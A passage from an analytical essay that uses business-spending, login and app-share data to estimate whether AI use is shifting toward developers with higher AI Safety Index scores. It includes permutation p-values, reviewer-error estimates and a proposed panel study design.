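It is less clear whether businesses left OpenAI or just added Anthropic. In January, about 4% of each company's customers cancelled each month, and Ramp concluded that businesses were adding a second supplier rather than switching. By May, Ramp reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier. Both count as growth for Anthropic in the Price equation. But if businesses only add suppliers, a safer developer can gain share without drawing customers away from a less safe one.

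Separate data from Okta, which manages employees' logins for large companies, support the direction of the shift. Anthropic passed OpenAI in enterprise accounts in March 2026 and in monthly active users a month later (Okta, 2026). But Anthropic still had less than a tenth as many active users as Microsoft 365, which includes AI features. Microsoft has no score in the AI Safety Index, so a calculation limited to the index's companies omits much of the AI that people use at work.

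### Other measures of use

Counting paying businesses gives a firm that spends $20 a month the same weight as one that spends millions. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what the index's businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. The index doesn't include consumers. The next table repeats the between-developer calculation with other measures of size and expresses each result as a contribution to the average score.

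| Measure of size | Period | Developers | Effect of selection between developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying businesses | December 2025 to April 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | +0.071 |
| Consumer app share | January 2025 to January 2026 | OpenAI, Google, xAI | −0.18 |
| Spending on tokens | Four weeks to October 23, 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | +0.034 |
| Number of tokens | Four weeks to October 23, 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | +0.014 |
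| Paying businesses | September to October 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | +0.002 |
| Paying businesses | September to October 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | −0.039 |

The sign changes when the calculation uses consumer market shares. ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% over the year, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Grok's from 1.6% to 15.2%, according to Apptopia data in Fortune (2026). Google and xAI, which makes Grok, both score lower than OpenAI, so the average score fell. The calculation uses the Summer 2025 scores, from the middle of the period, although the equation requires scores from the start.

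These figures don't include Anthropic's Claude. Even if Claude had started the year with no users and ended it with the entire 14.3% share that didn't belong to the other three apps, the effect for all four developers would still be −0.07. The period ended just before the dispute with the Pentagon made Claude the most downloaded app in the United States, so the effect might be different in a later year.

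Tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, are a closer measure of use than the number of customers. Ramp tracks them for businesses that connect their accounts to its spending software. In the four weeks to October 23, Anthropic's share of spending on tokens rose from 51.3% to 60.5%, and its share of tokens rose from 56.1% to 59.8%. But Kharazian reports that over October as a whole, spending on tokens grew by 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic, which would make the effect slightly negative. Comparing single weeks is evidently too unreliable to establish the sign.

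The last two rows show how much the result depends on which developers are included. In October, the share of businesses paying xAI, by then part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Because xAI scores only 0.65, including it changes the result from a tiny gain to a clear loss.

xAI matters less in the main calculation because it was below 2% in February and reached about 3% in June. Even if it had started from zero in December, the effect up to June would have been +0.03. So it's reasonable to say that paying businesses in this sample moved towards higher-scoring developers in the first half of 2026, but not that AI use in general did.

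### Why three developers allow almost no inference

The calculation describes what happened to three companies' customers, but it is weak evidence about whether safer developers tend to grow faster. Three companies can rank in six orders by growth. If safety and growth were unrelated, each order would be equally likely, so growth would match the safety ranking one time in six. The one-sided p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to safer developers if safety made no difference. With three developers, it can't be below 1/6, or about 0.17, and researchers usually require 0.05 or less.

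We can find the p-value by keeping each company's size and growth fixed and assigning the three scores in all six possible ways. Two of the six assignments give a covariance at least as large as the real one: the actual assignment and the one that swaps OpenAI's and Google's scores. The p-value is therefore 1/3. It is above the minimum possible value of 1/6 because Google has the lowest score but grew faster than OpenAI.

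A fourth developer would lower the minimum to 1/24, and a fifth to 1/120, but reaching either would require the two rankings to match perfectly. Adding weeks or months of data for the same three companies would help much less, since whatever made Anthropic grow in March probably also helped it in April.

A rival explanation is that Anthropic's growth came partly from a coding product that had become very popular early in the year, according to Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026).

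The monthly figures add some evidence on the Pentagon case. Anthropic's share of businesses rose from 24.4% to 30.6% in March, the month the government designated it a supply-chain risk. Ramp concludes that the threat did not deter businesses. The rise is good evidence against a mass departure of Anthropic's business customers, but the designation could still have lost it some large contracts while barely changing the number of customers.

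### How much the grades vary once size counts

The index lists every company equally, which makes developers look more different than they are for most users. For September 2026, Ramp gives customer figures for five of the companies in the index:

| | Safety score | Businesses paying |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 43.8% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 40.6% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.3% |
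| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.2% |

The variance of the scores is 0.97 if each company counts equally, but 0.20 if each is weighted by its number of paying businesses. The weighted variance is lower because Anthropic and OpenAI have 95% of the customer relationships and their scores are only 0.38 apart. About two-thirds of it comes from xAI, which has less than 5% of the relationships, so the result is sensitive to xAI's grade.

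For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in December 2025, weighting reduces the variance from 0.059 to 0.034. Calculating F, the between-developer share of variance, also requires the variation among each developer's own models, which these figures don't include.

### The data each term needs

| Term | Data needed | Who holds it | What is public | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between developers | Every developer's starting score and growth | Developers, app trackers, payment companies | Company grades and partial counts of customers, app users and tokens | Too few developers, and no measure that covers all use |
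| Within developers | Every model's starting score and growth | Developers, and companies that track token spending | Safety tests, mainly of flagship models, and some spending by model | No scores for cheaper models |
| Transmission | The same model's score at both dates, and its growth | Developers, and outsiders who repeat the tests | Policy revisions and company grades | Changes in tests or reviewers that look like changes in models |
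| Entry | The score and size of each newcomer at the end | Developers, and platforms that host many companies' models | Grades for a few newcomers and rough figures on their use | Disagreement about what counts as new |

Platforms that give businesses access to hundreds of models are a growing difficulty for every row, because a payment to one doesn't show whose model the business used. According to Ramp, 5.8% of AI-spending businesses used such a platform in June 2026. These businesses are heavy users, with median spending per employee about 23 times that of all AI-spending businesses.

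### Measuring selection inside a developer

Outsiders could make a first estimate of the within-developer term by combining safety test results for individual models with figures on each model's use. The Future of Life Institute's index already draws on several sets of tests. Stanford's HELM Safety includes tests of resistance to harmful requests, and the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks cover honesty under pressure and appropriate refusals. But the index uses results only for each company's flagship model, and estimating the within-developer term also requires scores for the cheaper models.

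Cheaper models account for much of the usage. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that expensive frontier models such as Opus, Fable and Sol accounted for 45% of tokens in late summer, down from a peak of 53% in August. Some businesses had made a cheaper model the default for all their staff. If such a model is less safe than the frontier model it replaces, switching to it to save money also lowers average safety.

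Some of the data on use already exists. Ramp's spending software records which model each charge is for, and Willison (2026) points to a breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026. An analyst could run the same safety tests on all of those models and calculate a within-developer covariance for Anthropic's customers in this sample. The sample covers only businesses that track their token spending closely, but the result would be the first measured value of a term that has so far only been illustrated.

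The result would also depend on whether models are weighted by spending or by tokens. In October, frontier models' share of spending rose from 67.7% to 69.5%, according to Kharazian. If frontier models scored one point higher than cheaper models on some safety test, that shift would raise the weighted average score by 0.018 points. A fall in their share of tokens from 53% to 45% would lower it by 0.08 points. These figures pool several developers' models, so an analyst would first have to separate shifts within each company from shifts between companies.

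Only developers have the records of earlier selection, before customers choose. Three kinds would be especially useful:

- **Logs of user tests.** For every candidate model, the log should give its safety scores, the number of test users, how many came back, and its share of traffic afterwards. It has to include the losing candidates, whose sycophancy scores are missing in the case of GPT-4o.
- **Release decisions.** A list of every candidate that reached the final stage, with the reason for accepting or rejecting it, would show how often safety concerns overruled user tests. A list of released models alone would make vetoes invisible.
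- **Computing budgets.** The covariance for projects needs the chip-hours each team actually used at two dates, and a rule for staff who change teams.

Developers would be reluctant to publish most of this data, but they might not have to. A company could calculate its own within-developer covariance and give outsiders only that number and its total use at the start of the period. An auditor could check the records privately. The company would have to agree on the safety score, the period and the measure of use beforehand, since otherwise it could try several and report the most flattering result.

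### A feasible panel study

A panel study, which measures the same units repeatedly, could estimate all three terms. It might follow the nine developers in the AI Safety Index for three years, measuring them at the start and then every quarter, for 13 rounds. If each developer had about five models with a meaningful share of use, each round would cover about 45 models. The sizes and error rates below are assumptions for planning such a study.

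The study would need two safety scores, one from a common set of automated tests run on each model and the other from reviewers' grades of practices that tests can't observe, such as monitoring during training. Researchers could add tests as risks changed, but they would have to keep a core set unchanged to compare scores over time. Part of that core set should stay secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass it.

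If a model passes 80% of 500 automated test items, the sampling standard error is about 1.8 percentage points for that score and about 2.5 points for a change between two rounds. With 2,000 items, the standard error of the change falls to about 1.3 points. Running the whole set twice in each round would show how much scores vary when nothing has changed. If the score of a model that kept the same name changed by more than that between rounds, this would suggest that its developer had altered the model, and the change would belong in the transmission term.

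Variation between reviewers is a bigger problem. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far its experts disagree. Suppose one reviewer's overall score for a company typically differs by half a grade point from the score a very large panel would give, and that reviewers err independently. The average of seven reviewers then has a standard error of 0.19, and the change between two editions has a standard error of 0.27. Google's drop of 0.07 is about a quarter of that. For a drop of that size to be twice its standard error, each edition would need about 400 reviewers.

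Errors of this size would also give the between-developer effect of +0.071 a standard error of about 0.05. That estimate of the standard error may be too large, since Anthropic has outscored OpenAI by at least 0.36 in each of the last three editions. But most of the reviewers served on more than one panel, so a shared bias could also produce a consistent lead.

The researchers could ask the same few reviewers to compare a company's old and new evidence side by side and grade the change directly, instead of hiring hundreds of reviewers. A consistently strict reviewer would be equally strict about both files, so the strictness would cancel out. Researchers could hide the dates and, where possible, the company names. They could also slip in some pairs of files in which nothing had changed, to measure how often reviewers see improvement or decline that isn't there.

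Reviewer error affects the terms differently. If a panel grades a fast-growing developer too generously at the start, the between-developer term comes out too high. If the next panel corrects the mistake, the apparent fall in the developer's grade makes the remainder too low by the same amount. Using two separate groups of reviewers at each date would help expose such errors, because the groups would probably make different mistakes.

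The study should report size separately in people, tokens and spending, because the sign can easily change depending on which measure is used. Before collecting data, the researchers would have to decide whether a new release counts as a descendant of an old model or as a new entrant. If a developer refused to share its figures, they could calculate each term with the highest and lowest plausible values, as in the check on Google above.

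Twelve quarters of growth for nine developers would give 108 observations, but they would not be independent. A suitable test would therefore shuffle whole safety histories among the developers, not single quarters. If we count the developers equally, chance alone would produce a correlation of about 0.58 or higher between safety and growth over the study 5% of the time. The panel could therefore detect a strong tendency for safer developers to grow faster but would probably miss a moderate one.

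It would estimate the within-developer term better. The researchers could compare about five models from each developer that share a brand and a sales force, and adjust for each model's price and age. Public figures now allow a rough estimate of selection between developers but no estimate of selection within them. With developers' cooperation, selection within developers would be easier to study than selection between them.
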